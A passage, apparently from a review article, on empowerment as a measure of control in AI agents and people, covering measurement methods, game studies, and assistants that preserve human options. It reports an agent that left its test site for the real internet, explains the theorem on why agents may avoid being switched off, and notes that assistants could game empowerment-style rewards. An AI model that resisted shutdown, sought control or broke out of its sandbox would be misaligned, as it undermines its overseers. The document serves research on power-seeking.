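1. Run the agent on many tasks. Record what it observes, what it does, and what it observes a random number of steps later.
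2. Turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation give similar results.
3. Train one network to score how well a later observation fits the current one, and another to do the same when it also knows the action. Both learn by telling the true later observation from observations in other runs.
4. Subtract the first score from the second. The average difference estimates how much information the action carries about the future.

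In text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact calculation was possible, the rank correlation between estimated and exact empowerment ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Agents with higher empowerment also tended to earn more reward. When the models were not allowed to reason in writing before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and performance also fell.

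The next test used WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. Empowerment was strongly correlated with reward in three of its four areas. But the test included only four models, all from 2024 and early 2025, and the correlation across all the WebArena results was much weaker, at 0.39.

The exceptions show how an agent can have high empowerment and still perform badly. In the shopping tasks, empowerment was high but unrelated to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could find the right pages but then failed at reasoning about prices. On the copy of Reddit, a Qwen model had high empowerment but performed badly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, all three models tested failed nearly every task. The smaller ones had more empowerment because they invented many different invalid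 commands, each of which produced a different error message. They could control which message appeared, but that control was as useless as control over the dials of the lock.

The correlations don't directly test whether seeking empowerment prepares an agent for tasks. These agents were pursuing goals the researchers had set, and the successful ones had to influence their surroundings to reach them. The variety of goals also affects the score. An agent that always took the same action in the same situation would score zero, however capable it was, because its action would carry no information beyond the situation.

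### People playing without a score

Large-scale evidence about people comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game with no score. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to make up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million combinations tried by 29,493 players.

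Here, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements a player can make by combining it with others. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to only one. The game involves no chance, so this resembles counting the reachable cells in a grid. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment, a tendency that was almost absent in simulated random play. They were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements. Other successes made them more likely to stop, perhaps because players like to finish after making something new.

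Players couldn't look up these numbers, so they had to guess from what they knew about the world. When Brändle and colleagues removed the recognisable meanings of the elements in a follow-up experiment, the effect of empowerment disappeared. People apparently used common sense to judge that a human would be useful for more things than an alien. Using common sense this way avoids a problem that agents had in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, where they estimated the empowerment of every unvisited state as zero.

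The game can't show whether players value options for their own sake, because nearly everything that increases a player's options is also progress. A player who only wants to collect many elements should also prefer those that lead to many others. A simulated player that used the true empowerment values did better than people, as one would expect if empowerment and the implicit task are closely aligned.

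*Crafter*, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, offers more varied activities. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played it for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal. The researchers estimated the one-step empowerment of each state from what the player had experienced, then summed the estimates for each player. In both groups, players with higher totals reached more of the game's milestones. The diversity of states visited also predicted milestones in both groups, but information gain did so only in adults.

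Part of the relation with empowerment may come from how Lidayan and colleagues calculated it. They treated untried actions as giving no control and summed over all states, so a player who discovered more of the game would tend to have a higher total whatever their motive. They also didn't train an agent on empowerment for comparison, because the calculation was too demanding. The study fits the idea that people explore to gain control, but it can't rule out that the control is instead a result of exploring.

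### Capable agents that keep their options open

Agents may seek control even if nobody rewards them for it. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal agents tend to prefer actions that keep many future options open, if the environment has certain symmetries and the reward is uncertain. For example, if one door leads to five rooms and another leads to one, and the best room is equally likely to be any of the six, the first door has a five in six chance of being the right choice. An agent that has been switched off has no options, so similar reasoning gives agents with many different goals a reason to avoid being switched off. The main objection is that the theorem concerns optimal agents and rewards that don't systematically favour particular states, whereas real training uses specific rewards and produces imperfect agents. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for control-seeking,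 but it doesn't predict how common it will be.

The objection offers no reassurance if the agent's objective is empowerment itself. Such an agent seeks control by design, even control it has no use for. Song and colleagues' measurement method could help to detect this. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Entering a valid password had an average empowerment of 0.15 bits, while invalid attempts averaged −0.11 (the estimate can fall below zero, although true mutual information can't). The estimate therefore rose when the agent gained access, though no one had told the system that passwords matter.

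### Giving the control to someone else

Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an assistant should receive extra reward for the empowerment of the person it helps. The assistant can then be useful without knowing what the person wants, by keeping the person's options open. Their method measures empowerment by the diversity of the final states the person can reach, rather than by channel capacity. The main weakness of this substitute is that diversity alone doesn't show who controls the outcome. An assistant might increase diversity by making the results of the person's actions less predictable, which would lower true empowerment.

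Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) developed a method that works in larger environments and rewards the assistant for the influence of the person's actions on future states. The assistant does not have to infer the person's goals, which it could get wrong. If rewards are spread evenly over states, more influence guarantees a higher minimum for the person's expected reward, though this guarantee has the same limits as the theorem about J. Another objection is that helping one person control the future can take control from others. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, later researchers found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of the worlds they generated.

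The same paper describes an assistant that would choose the wrong kind of help even with only one person present. The person has three turns and one of four possible goals, and the assistant can provide either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. On each turn the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows 8³ = 512 sequences and gives 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person go straight to any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or not at all, which allows 13 sequences and gives 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, with which the person can't reach any goal.

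One might instead reward the assistant for goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens. The useless switches would then score zero, because the person has no reason to use them differently for different goals. But suppose there are two goals, and the interface delivers the one the person pursues 90 per cent of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface to deliver the other goal instead, goal revelation remains 0.9 bits because an observer can still infer which goal the person wanted, even though the person never gets that goal.

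The alternative is to measure attainment directly. For each possible goal g, the assistant estimates the probability C(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried. It then combines these into

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is at least 1, and larger values favour a few goals the person can achieve reliably over many that they might achieve. With four goals that the person can certainly attain, the score is 2. If every goal is unattainable, it is minus infinity, so both the useless switches and the rewired interface get the lowest possible score. The paper also proves that a high score guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and therefore of empowerment, whereas neither of those guarantees attainment. The main objection is that someone has to specify the possible goals and predict how the person would pursue them. An assistant may also be able to raise its score by influencing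 which goals are on the list, and the paper makes no claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.
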